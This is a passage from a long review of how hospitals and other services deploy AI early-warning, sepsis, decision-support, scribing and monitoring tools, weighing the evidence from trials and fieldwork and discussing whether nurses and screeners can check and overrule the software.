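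The group had decided not to send the message to the bedside nurse or the attending doctor, partly to spare them extra administration and partly to avoid delay. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* adds that the message gives the main reason for the alert. That helps a team that has never met the patient, though the patient's nurse could tell them much more.

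The software sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive-care-level treatment, has moved to comfort care (which aims to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life), or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the previous six hours. These suppression rules exist because repeated messages about a patient whom staff are already treating would lead the team to ignore its phones.

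The six-hour rule is the risky one because it blocks further alerts even if nobody has acted on the first. Suppose Mr Lund's hospital had such a rule and his nurse received a sepsis alert at 20:40. If he were confused and still untreated at 21:50, the software couldn't text the response team until 02:40. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, uses a similar rule for its own deterioration system, which silences every page about a patient for six hours after the first, partly to let new data accumulate. A safer version would start the silence only after someone had examined the patient and recorded a plan, and would end it early if the score rose sharply. No trial here compared suppression rules, so this judgement is based on how they work.

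Thomas Nahass and colleagues published an evaluation of the scheme in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% before the scheme to 18.6% after it began. The share of stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjusting for differences in patients' risk, the researchers estimated an 18% reduction in the odds of death.

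In the raw figures, the odds fell by 24%, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of the effect. Patients in the later period were evidently at somewhat lower risk to begin with, and the adjustment could account only for differences that the researchers measured.

The extra team visits also seem unlikely to account for the whole benefit. Of every 1,000 high-risk patients, about 122 more had an activation and 45 fewer died, or about 33 fewer using the adjusted figure. If the extra activations alone were responsible, more than one in four would have had to save a life. That would be remarkable, because ILCOR's *Medical emergency systems rapid response teams for adult in hospital patients* describes the effect of these teams on survival as uncertain. The teams may also have reached some patients earlier than they otherwise would have, and ward staff may have become quicker to act on their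 own.

More than six in ten high-risk stays still had no activation after the scheme began. Suppression rules probably explain some of these, and teams may have checked on other patients without a formal activation. It would be useful to know in how many of the remaining stays someone received an alert and judged it unimportant.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot separate

Pennic writes that the New Jersey study "proved" that the scheme worked. Xi (2026) more cautiously reports an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*. The hospitals introduced several changes at once, and Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* attributes the benefit to the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams.

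A before-and-after comparison can't show how much the model, the alert, the training and any extra staff each contributed to saving patients, which matters to a hospital that can afford only one of them. Each would need its own comparison. To test the model, a hospital could replace the Epic index with NEWS and keep everything else the same. To test the alert, it could calculate the score for every patient but hide it from staff for a random half. To test the training, a group of hospitals could educate staff about deterioration without turning on the software. To test staffing, another group could enlarge the response team and change nothing else.

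Other changes can also affect the results. RWJBarnabas was finishing the installation of Epic across its hospitals in the same year it introduced the index everywhere, and staff use a record system better as they get used to it. Better charting could change who counts as high-risk. If nurses enter observations more often, the software is more likely to record a brief score of 60, so patients who are less ill join the red group. This lowers the group's mortality even if no more patients survive.

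Patients who score just below 60 make a useful comparison group. They were treated in the same hospitals, by nurses with the same training, but no message was sent about them. Suppose, with invented figures, that mortality fell by 1 percentage point in this group and by 4.5 points among red patients over the same period. The message might then account for the 3.5-point difference, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This method can understate the benefit of the whole scheme, since the training may also help patients who score below 60. It can also overstate the benefit of the message if teams busy with red patients neglect the comparison group.

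### Just above and just below the line

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a Stanford study built around an alert threshold, covering four general medical units from January 2021 to November 2022. When a patient's Epic score crossed the threshold, an alert started a shared procedure for the nurse and the doctor.

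The method is called regression discontinuity. Patients with slightly different scores have nearly the same risk, so without an alert the rate of bad outcomes should rise smoothly with the score. If the rate drops suddenly at the score where alerts begin, the alert and the procedure are the likely reason. In symbols, with an outcome *Y*, a score *s* and a threshold *c*:

effect = (average *Y* as *s* approaches *c* from above) − (average *Y* as *s* approaches *c* from below)

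Training and staffing don't change at the threshold, so they can't easily explain the drop. This makes the design better than a before-and-after comparison for judging the alert, although its results apply only to patients near the threshold. The Hospitalist reports that the study included 9,938 patients, but only 963 were close enough to the threshold for the main analysis.

The researchers recorded an escalation if a patient had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Escalations were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 20.1, so the effect could be very large or almost nothing. In *Epic deterioration index falls short*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Epic's spokesperson described this as a 10% reduction for hospitalized patients, which confuses percentage points with per cent and extends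 the result to patients far from the threshold.

Escalations are harder to interpret than deaths as an outcome. Fewer rapid response calls counted as a success at Stanford, while in New Jersey more calls counted as a sign that the scheme was working. Both readings make sense, because an early bedside meeting between nurse and doctor, as at Stanford, may make an emergency call unnecessary, whereas a message to the response team, as in New Jersey, is supposed to bring the team. But a fall in calls could also mean that staff handled a dangerously ill patient themselves for too long. Studies that measure only escalations therefore need other evidence that the patients did well.

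The Stanford arrangement would have changed the nurse's call about Mr Lund in a way that texting a team wouldn't. The nurse phoned a doctor who knew nothing about the alert, and had to explain a number that the nurse himself only partly understood. If both had received the alert and had agreed beforehand what it required of them, the call could have started with what to do about Mr Lund, although the doctor would still have been busy with another patient who was bleeding.

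### Accurate alerts without fewer deaths

*A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (Bailey and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomized crossover study on eight general wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis between 2007 and 2011. When a patient reached the alert threshold, the software paged a nurse on some wards but not on others. It predicted deterioration well. About 15% of patients who reached the threshold later went to intensive care, against 3% of the rest, and about 10% died, against 1%. Yet patients whose nurses received the page were no less likely to go to intensive care or die than those whose nurses didn't.

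One reason may have been that the ward nurse had too little time or authority to do much, so the hospital's researchers sent the alerts to the rapid response team instead. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef and colleagues, 2014) describes 571 patients on eight medical units. The software sent the team alerts for one group and hid them for the other. In the first group, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% in the second. The first group's stays were shorter, averaging 8.4 days against 9.4, but Monash Health's *EMR Based Patient Deterioration Identification* (2023) notes that mortality didn't fall.

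The St Louis trial sent alerts by the same route as in New Jersey, but it was too small to contradict the New Jersey result. Its figures are compatible with anything from a 36% reduction in the odds of a transfer to a 49% increase. A trial would need about 2,400 high-risk patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 23.1% to 19.8%, roughly the adjusted effect in New Jersey. The St Louis result suggests that sending an accurate alert to a capable team doesn't guarantee a large benefit, though the trial could have missed a moderate one.

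### Sepsis alerts and the people who treat

Software has a more specific task in sepsis because the next steps are well known: taking blood cultures, measuring lactate, and giving antibiotics and fluids. The alert can go to someone who can start these steps.

TREWS, a machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins University, prompts a clinician authorized to prescribe to review the patient and record whether sepsis is likely. Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 on 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours than among those whose alert was not.

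Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study compares faster responses with slower ones, rather than care with and without the software. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner on a quiet shift or when the patient has textbook sepsis, and such patients could do better for those reasons. The researchers adjusted for many differences in the patients' condition, but patient records don't show how busy the doctor was. Hospitals can still learn from the way TREWS requires an answer. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, so in those cases somebody looked at the patient's case and left a judgement that others could read.

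At the University of California San Diego, COMPOSER, a model that withholds predictions for patients unlike those in its training data, sends sepsis alerts to emergency department nurses. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments introduced it. Deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17% relative to the expected rate, and the share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatments rose by 5 percentage points. The alert may have helped by leading more patients to receive all of these treatments. But the study compared two periods, so it has the same limits as the New Jersey study.

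SCREEN, the largest randomized test of a sepsis alert, used a rule called qSOFA rather than machine learning. The trial, which Critical Care Reviews summarizes, took place in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. qSOFA counts how many of three signs a patient has: fast breathing (at least 22 breaths a minute), low systolic blood pressure (100 or less) and an altered mental state. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all wards started with the alerts hidden and groups of wards switched them on in random order until every ward had them. This lets researchers separate the effect of the alerts from a general improvement over time, which matters for a trial that ran through the pandemic.

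Arabi and colleagues found that, after adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alerts. So an alert can save lives using a rule simple enough for a nurse to apply in her head. But the simple rule triggers late for some patients. Mr Lund would have no qSOFA signs at 18:00, one at 20:50 and all three at 21:50. The alert requires two signs, so it would reach his nurse more than an hour after the AI system's alert did.

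### How much a better score adds

If a rule with three signs can reduce deaths, it is fair to ask what a more complex model adds. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared three commercial AI products, including the Epic index, with three simple sums of points on the same patients at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. They measured each score by the chance that a patient who later deteriorated had a higher score than one who didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best AI score, eCART, reached 0.895. NEWS came second at 0.831, and the Epic index was behind it at 0.808.

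The index credited with saving lives in New Jersey ranked below NEWS, a score that nurses can add up by hand. The New Jersey result could still be correct, but the team that came to the bedside and the training around it are more likely explanations than the model. The hospitals might have done as well by texting the same team about a high NEWS total.

A much larger Danish study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, suggests that the answer depends on the patient. Its researchers compared NEWS with a machine-learning model that also used laboratory results and medical history, in 2,080,765 hospital encounters at 15 hospitals. Both tried to predict death within 24 hours. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, reports how many more deaths the model correctly identified:

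| Patients | Extra correct identifications per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All | At most 1.9 |
| NEWS total of 0 to 4 | 0.9 |
| NEWS total of 7 or more | 78.1 |

Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable. The figures support that for this type of model, with some reservations. Few patients with low totals die within a day, so even a perfect model could add little in that group. A total of 7 already calls for an emergency assessment under the Royal College of Physicians' rule, so the model would mainly be useful there for deciding whom the team should see first. The study measured predictions on old records, so nobody received an alert or treated a patient differently because of one.

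The result also doesn't contradict CONCERN, because the Danish model used readings and history, while CONCERN uses nurses' behaviour. Mr Lund's NEWS total was 1 in the afternoon, so he was in the group for which extra laboratory values hardly helped.

An earlier study of alerts in use may show the same pattern. In a before-and-after comparison summarized by Monash Health, mortality fell significantly only on a unit with older patients who had several illnesses, and emergency team calls also rose there. One unit is weak evidence, but a hospital with limited staff could reasonably introduce alerts first on the wards with its frailest patients.

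### Nurse, remote screener or response team

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, sent its model's alerts to nurses in a remote centre rather than to ward staff. The model calculated risk from the electronic record, and the nurses reviewed the records of patients it flagged. If a nurse found cause for concern, she contacted the rapid response team at the patient's hospital, which assessed the patient and worked out a plan with the ward doctor.

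Kaiser introduced the programme at its northern Californian hospitals one after another. Its researchers compared patients who reached the alert threshold while the programme was running with similar patients at hospitals that hadn't started, whose scores they calculated without telling anyone. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the programme. Because the hospitals started at different times, general trends are less likely to explain the result than in a single before-and-after comparison, although the hospitals did not start in random order. The programme also brought in supportive care staff to ask seriously ill patients what treatment they wanted, which a dying patient may need more than a bed in intensive care.

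The studies together cover most of the ways to send a warning:

| Who received it | Where | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse | Barnes-Jewish | Randomized crossover | No clear change in transfers or deaths |
| Emergency nurse | San Diego (COMPOSER) | Before and after | Sepsis deaths 17% lower |
| Nurse and doctor together | Stanford | Either side of a threshold | Escalations 10.4 points lower |
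| Remote nurse, then response team | Kaiser Permanente | Staggered introduction | 30-day deaths 16% lower |
| Response team | Barnes-Jewish | Randomized patients | No clear change in transfers or deaths; stays about a day shorter |
| Response team | RWJBarnabas | Before and after | Odds of death 18% lower |
| Anyone who opened the record | CONCERN | Randomized units | Risk of death 36% lower |

No study randomized hospitals between alert routes, and the models, patients and methods all differ, so the table doesn't support a ranking of the routes. Sending alerts to a response team was associated with fewer deaths in one study but not in another, and the same was true of sending them to a nurse. The comparison does show where each route is likely to fail.

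A bedside nurse can check an alert against the patient within a minute. She knows whether he looks different from this morning and whether the sensor has come loose. But she may have five other patients. On a ward like Mr Lund's she also can't prescribe anything, so the usefulness of an alert sent to her depends on her ability to get someone else to come.

A remote nurse has time to read the record properly, and she protects the response team from false alerts, which are most of the alerts on an ordinary ward. However, she reads the same record as the software, so her approval isn't an independent check, and she wouldn't know from the record that Mr Lund is clammy. The remote centre also costs money and adds a step, and someone at the hospital must still respond.

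A response team has the skill and authority, which the nurse lacks, to treat the patient as soon as it arrives, but it has to find out what has been happening from someone who was there. If the alert bypasses the nurse, she may not learn that her patient is in danger until the team arrives. Every false alert also takes the team away from another patient.

To keep practitioners aware, it is probably best to alert the nurse and whoever can treat the patient at the same time, and to add a remote screener where false alerts would otherwise overwhelm the team. None of these trials measured awareness. CONCERN's designers wanted to improve the whole team's understanding of a patient, but a lower death rate can't show whether staff understood more or only reached the patient sooner.

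### AI Consult in Nairobi

In a clinic, a wrong diagnosis or prescription is a more common danger than a sudden collapse, and an alert can reach the clinician while she is still deciding. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built its AI Consult tool with this in mind. As the clinician fills in the record, the tool sends the entries to a language model, GPT-4o in the study, which checks them for mistakes. A green light means the model has found no problem. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Only red, which marks a possible danger to the patient, interrupts her. She has to read the red alert before she goes on, but she still makes the decision.

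The clinician forms her own view first, and the model responds to what she has written. This avoids some of the anchoring on early AI suggestions that experiments have found, but it also limits the tool to commenting on what she records. If she never asks about a stiff neck, the model may flag the missing question, but it can't examine the patient.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others didn't. The research team included staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which developed the tool's model. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. It prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18.

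Those two figures imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of the visits without the tool. Either care was quite poor or the reviewers were strict. They were also judging from notes, so a clinician who responds to a red light by writing down a symptom she had already asked about will seem to have made fewer errors, even though the patient's care is the same. Patients' own reports don't settle whether the tool improved care, because the difference between the groups could be chance. About 3.8% of those in the AI group later said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group.

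The most useful finding for designers is that clinicians with AI Consult left fewer red warnings unresolved after Penda started coaching them. The software recorded red warnings in both groups, but only clinicians with the tool could see them. At first, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning was about the same in both groups, at more than a third. Penda then started to coach clinicians, track how they used the tool and recognize those who used it well. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. The model and the interruptions were the same throughout, so most of the change seems to have come from the coaching.

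Those rates also show how hard it is to interrupt only for serious concerns. A red light appeared in more than a third of visits, and a clinician who sees them that often will soon decide for herself which ones to take seriously. Penda has since worked with PATH, a global health organization, on a randomized trial that examines patient outcomes.

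## Fieldwork and records of practitioners working with AI

Penda's clinicians acted on more of the red warnings once someone coached them, although the software had not changed. Trials seldom record in detail how staff work with the software, such as how they are coached, who may overrule it and what happens to a nurse who does. Researchers learn this by interviewing staff and reading records of everyday decisions, and public inquiries sometimes ask hospitals for written accounts. This evidence can explain why a practitioner who is formally responsible is unable to step in, but it can't establish that a system saves lives.

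### Who can overrule the software

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, an American policy research centre, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a study of nurses who work with AI. It opens with a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional nurse. She has spent the week trying and failing to find someone who can override the AI scheduling system. A virtual nurse whose name and location she never learns calls her away from one patient to check on another. Later she looks for mistakes in a third patient's AI-written summaries and orders. Her shift is a composite of several nurses' experiences, so it doesn't show that any one nurse has faced all these problems in one night.

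The evidence behind it comes from eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, followed by a workshop with about 60. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has criticized how hospitals use AI. A group this small can show that an arrangement exists somewhere, but according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), Wells and Park accept that they can't tell how common these experiences are, or whether they differ between commercial, non-profit and public hospitals.

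HCA Healthcare uses a program called Timpani to plan nurses' shifts at more than 130 of its hospitals. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom Wells and Park call Luke, said that nobody at his hospital could change the schedules Timpani published. A team in Nashville controlled them, and staff could reach that team only through the app. HCA replied that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override a schedule when patients need it, and that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to judge the tool.

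Both accounts could be accurate. A manager may have the authority to change a schedule, but if a nurse on the ward at three in the morning can't reach her, that authority doesn't help that night's patients. HCA could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how often its managers change Timpani's schedules and how long nurses wait for an answer. Its figure that staff get 98% of their shift preferences doesn't measure either of these.

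Nurses report similar trouble with clinical scores. In a survey described in National Nurses United's *Risky Business*, about two-thirds of nurses said computer-generated ratings of acuity (how much care a patient needs) did not match their own assessment, and 29% said they could not override the ratings when they disagreed. Where software predicts patients' outcomes or complications, 40% said they could not modify the scores (Advisory Board, 2024). The figures come from a union that opposes these tools, so they may overstate the problem.

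Locking a calculated score can be reasonable, because if every nurse could overwrite it, nobody could later tell what the software had predicted or find a fault in it. Locking becomes a problem when the score automatically determines a further decision. A nurse who disagrees with a deterioration score can still phone a doctor. But if an acuity rating sets the number of nurses on the next shift, she can do nothing unless she can change the rating or reach somebody who will. A sensible design would keep the software's number, record the nurse's own rating next to it, and staff the ward for the higher of the two until someone senior has reviewed them.

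Nurses have practical reasons to want to stay aware and be able to intervene. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that hospitals across the United States adopted Epic's sepsis model, which later evaluations found substantially less accurate than advertised. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that its second version performs better.

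### A doctor at the bedside first

An alert can also bypass the nurse. Anna Stone, a nurse at St. Luke's Upper Bucks hospital in Pennsylvania, noticed on the first round of her shift that a patient's heart rate was high. Before she could open the chart and decide whether to call for help, a critical-care doctor rushed to the bedside. Monitoring software had detected a drop in the patient's oxygen level and alerted the critical-care team, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests*.

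St. Luke's uses the Epic Deterioration Index, the same score the New Jersey hospitals use. When a patient's score passes 60, an alert goes to a remote centre where a nurse monitors all the patients on three screens. If the patient is getting worse quickly, the software may also alert the ward staff or the rapid response team directly. St. Luke's says the approach contributed to a 34% fall in cardiac arrests between 2022 and 2024. The hospital's own figure has the same weakness as other comparisons of one period with another.

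At first, Stone knew about her patient's heart rate and could see the patient, while the doctor knew about the oxygen. Each needed what the other knew, but they would put it together only if the doctor stopped to ask. Stone had also noticed a sign and just begun to work out what it meant when somebody else finished doing so for her. This hardly matters if it happens once, and the patient got help sooner. But if it happens every week, her judgement may fade like the skills of Bainbridge's operators, and she may come to see her own observations as unnecessary.

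Stone herself said she found it reassuring to have the tool monitoring patients while she was out of the room. Her colleague Matthew Zheng, a critical-care doctor, said it helps doctors catch up quickly on patients they have moved out of intensive care. So the same software may make a doctor who is far from the patient more aware, while making the nurse who is close less aware. Besides alerting both of them, a hospital could require the arriving doctor to first ask the nurse what she has seen.

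### What experienced clinicians asked for

Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, showed prototype early warning displays to seven doctors and eight nurses and interviewed each for about an hour. The displays used scores from eCART, the model that came first in the Yale New Haven comparison. Butler and colleagues sorted the answers into six themes. Clinicians valued the scores, with reservations, and found them most useful for deciding which patient to see first. They wanted information about the particular patient beside the score, and some explanation of what had gone into it. They also wanted a display that was easy to interpret, and how they wanted to customize it varied with their role.

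The individual remarks are more useful to a designer than the themes. One doctor said he would pay less attention to a high score that was falling than to a lower one that was rising, which supports showing the trend. Another described a patient who was sent home because the doctor saw an oxygen saturation of 100% and didn't know the patient was on extra oxygen. The number was correct but misleading without that fact. The study's title comes from a doctor's warning that a new display with a different colour scheme would force clinicians to switch codes in a stressful moment, because they already know how their record system marks abnormal results.

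A different doctor found displays that list the factors behind a score ambiguous. He reads such a list as showing what to worry about in the patient, but the designers may only have meant to explain how the model reached its number. Those purposes can conflict, because the factor that raises a score most may be the patient's age, which doctors can't treat. He suggested hiding the list behind a link for people who want to know why the score is three. Another participant would use the score to find patients he wasn't yet worried about, but not to check whether his treatment was working, because he couldn't tell whether the model took that treatment into account.

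These clinicians were reacting to pictures, and preferences can mislead, as with the nurses who preferred the monitor they worked less well with. Interviews like these are better for finding out how people might misread a screen than for choosing the best screen.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) had already interviewed clinicians who used TREWS, the sepsis system that asks a prescriber to record a judgement, for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. As the title suggests, they wanted to know how hospitals could get clinicians to use such software. That was a natural concern in 2022, but adoption doesn't show whether clinicians can intervene, since someone may use a system every day and never disagree with it.

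### Knowing a patient through a drafted note

Software now also writes part of the record that clinicians rely on. An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note, which the clinician is supposed to check. Early studies suggest that clinicians who use one spend less time on records. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) accept that this is promising but argue that scribes have changed the work rather than removed it. They base their argument on human-factors research and early studies, and did not run a new experiment.

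A doctor checking a drafted note may spot an invented sentence, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. If the draft leaves out a patient's remark about a tight chest, the doctor will catch this only if she remembers the remark, perhaps at the end of a clinic after seeing ten similar patients. A draft can also turn a tentative idea into a decision, so that "we might stop the tablets" becomes "tablets stopped". Colleagues who read the note later are the least able to spot the change because they weren't in the room.

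Preston and colleagues also point out that clinicians think by writing. While a doctor chooses what to include and puts it in order, she may realize that the story doesn't fit her diagnosis. If the software does the choosing, she loses that chance, and a trainee may never develop the habit. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris's finding that people lose awareness when they receive information passively. A hospital could test this by asking doctors questions about patients whose notes they wrote and patients whose notes they only approved.

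The usual safeguard is to make the clinician responsible for the final text. Preston and colleagues consider this fragile because a scribe is usually right and its appeal is speed, so careful checking starts to seem like a waste of time. They doubt that training or accountability can fix this, and the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan who followed flawed advice are some evidence for that view. They suggest instead that the software help with recall and structure while the clinician writes the important judgements herself, which would save less time but keep her thinking about them.

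Nursing is harder to record because much of it happens in silence. At Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach, nurses on one unit have begun to speak their findings aloud during head-to-toe assessments while Epic's software drafts the chart. In TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI*, the hospital's chief nursing officer says that learning to narrate was one of the biggest difficulties for staff, and that patients who hear the findings ask more questions. The hospital has no measurements from the nursing pilot yet.

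Narration might have helped Mr Lund. If his day nurse had said "forehead clammy" when she touched his forehead, the sign could have reached the record without any typing. But she touched it between rounds, when the device would probably have been off. Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, interviews the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, who wonders how anyone will separate small talk from essential information. If a daughter says her father isn't himself, software could easily mistake her comment for small talk.

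Some tools then summarize the record for the next nurse. Oracle Health's version is meant to reduce manual chart review, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses*, which is attractive to a nurse taking over several patients at once. But when the notes are also AI drafts, software has selected the information twice, and the summary can't restore anything the drafts left out. Mr Lund's night nurse might have read "mild fever, no alerts", which he already knew from the handover. Had he read the entries himself, he might have noticed that nobody took any readings between 14:00 and 18:00. A summary should therefore link each statement to the original entry and show when someone last examined the patient.

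### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that practitioners can resist a wrong score in real work comes from outside hospitals and arose by accident. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk tool on its child-welfare hotline, where screeners decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. For each child, the tool uses county records to predict the chances that the authorities will place the child outside the home and that someone will report the family again. It converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

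Because of a software fault, some database queries wrongly returned zero. Suppose a child should have had a placement score of 19, partly because of three earlier reports about the family. If the query for those reports returned zero instead of three, the score might be 15, and the mandatory label would disappear.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared screeners' decisions with both the score they saw and the score they should have seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to make the comparison possible. Screeners had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. Yet they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it meant asking a supervisor.

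The screeners' access to other information explains this better than general distrust does. They had heard the caller, and they could open the county's records and see the three earlier reports. A summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) also stresses this access to the correct data. People who have seen software make mistakes sometimes reject its advice altogether, which researchers call algorithm aversion, but screeners who did that would have rejected right and wrong scores alike.

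The screeners could usefully check the software's output against the records it had used because the records were right and the tool had misread them. The same check would not have helped Mr Lund at 16:00, when the record was out of date. Practitioners therefore need access to the data behind a score and to a source that the software lacks.

The result has limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the decisions against the corrected score, which is itself a prediction, rather than against what later happened to the children. Many of the errors were small. Some screeners had presumably also done the job before the tool existed, and screeners who have always had a score may be worse at doubting it. The study also doesn't show that screeners knew about the fault, which was discovered only some time after the tool went into use. They may have corrected its effects one call at a time without anyone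 realizing that the software was broken. If the county had looked for patterns in screeners' disagreements with the score, it might have found the fault sooner.

Under the approval rule, a screener needed permission to close a high-scoring call but could send a low-scoring one for investigation on her own judgement. This makes it harder to overlook a child in danger, but also leads to more investigations of families who have done nothing wrong. A hospital could do the same by letting any nurse escalate despite a low score and asking for a second opinion only when someone wants to dismiss a high one. The Royal College of Physicians' rule about concern already covers escalation despite a low score.

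### Cameras on mental-health wards

The Pittsburgh screeners still took every call themselves, but on some mental-health wards the worry is that a machine will replace the patient contact through which staff gather their own information. Oxevision uses an infrared camera near the ceiling to measure the pulse and breathing of a patient alone in a room, and alerts staff to signs of distress or unusual activity. BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* reports that half of England's mental-health trusts, the public bodies that run these services, used it. The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths of people under mental-health care in Essex, has taken evidence about it.

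Some of that evidence consists of allegations. Campaigners told the inquiry that staff had relied too much on the system. Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* reports that lawyers for two patients' families feared staff might leave the camera responsible for watching a patient. The Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025) mentions inquests that involved rooms with Oxevision, but the presence of a camera doesn't show that anyone relied on it or that it contributed to a death. In BBC's *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*, an executive of the Essex trust accepts that staff could misuse the system, which is not an admission that they did.

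The hospitals' own documents are stronger evidence. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) describes how four trusts outside Essex used the system. North East London's rules described it as a "safety net" between the observations that staff still had to make, and instructed staff not to treat it as a replacement. A 2021 safety assessment considered several risks, including that the software might show the wrong data or that staff might fail to act on a danger, and rated them all acceptable.

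By contrast, an internal review in July 2025, when the trust was considering a new contract, found insufficient evidence that the system achieved its aims. It also raised significant safety concerns and recommended ending the system's use in bedrooms. The trust has since removed the system from most wards but kept the cameras, switched on by default, in rooms where staff isolate very disturbed patients and rooms where police bring people in crisis.

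Oxford Health, by contrast, plans to have Oxevision in 25 of its 26 mental-health wards by June 2026. Its staff and patients gave generally positive feedback, although the trust's analysis of the benefits was limited. Oxford had a good reason to try the system, because regular checks at night can wake patients and damage their relationship with staff. A camera can show that a patient is breathing normally, but checking in person also lets a nurse ask how the patient feels. East London uses the system only in isolation rooms, and its nursing director warned of an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation".

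Two expert witnesses with a background in statistics found only limited and cautious support for camera-based monitoring systems and no strong independent evidence that they make patients safer. Edwards writes in *Mental health services in Essex*, published in his newsletter, that the witnesses thought the technology would most likely save money by reducing one-to-one observation, in which a staff member stays with a single patient. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of the technology as a safety net. If managers or doctors order less one-to-one observation because there is a camera, patients may see less of the staff even when every nurse follows the rules and makes every required check.

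Some American hospitals seem to make the substitution openly. None of the nurses in AI Now's focus groups had used Oxevision, but El Financiero reports that one in Nevada said his hospital had replaced the people who sat with patients at risk of falling. A single remote worker, whom he believed to be in Oregon, watched patients at five sites, and he didn't know how many patients that was in total. A nurse who doesn't know how many patients a remote colleague is watching can't judge how far to rely on that colleague's attention.

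### Time and protection from blame

The screeners in Pittsburgh had their own information and permission to disagree with the AI. Practitioners also need time to use both, and they need to believe that nobody will hold their disagreement against them.

Staffing has a larger effect on that time than any feature of the screen. At a protest in Florida, Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse at an HCA hospital, said that her department had started shifts with fewer staff since Timpani arrived, and that this delayed tests, medicines and proper assessments. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) also reports that Palantir, which worked with HCA on the program, has called the union's claims baseless and says its software gets patients into beds quicker and prevents deaths. One nurse's account can't settle that dispute, but having more patients does leave a nurse less time for each.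 In a 12-hour shift, a nurse has 144 minutes per patient with five patients and 120 with six, and that time has to include checking any AI output.

Checking AI output also takes time. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes an August 2026 Black Book Research survey of 202 nurses. Of these nurses, 63% said AI tools had added tasks without removing old ones, and 55% said they spent more time validating or correcting AI output. Even if the nurses were a random sample, each figure could be off by about seven percentage points.

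Only 38% of them felt safe overriding AI. More than half said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and about half said managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes five minutes of explanation, a nurse who disagrees 12 times in a shift loses an hour. She will probably learn to object only when she is certain, which she seldom can be when a patient is just starting to deteriorate.

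Fear of blame also distorts the information that the software receives. In the same survey, 52% of nurses said they had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid being flagged. CONCERN calculates risk from the timing of documentation, so nurses who change their charting to avoid one system's flags may make another system's risk scores less accurate. A third of the nurses were also less willing to report near misses, and those reports are how a hospital would learn about a dangerous recommendation that somebody caught in time.

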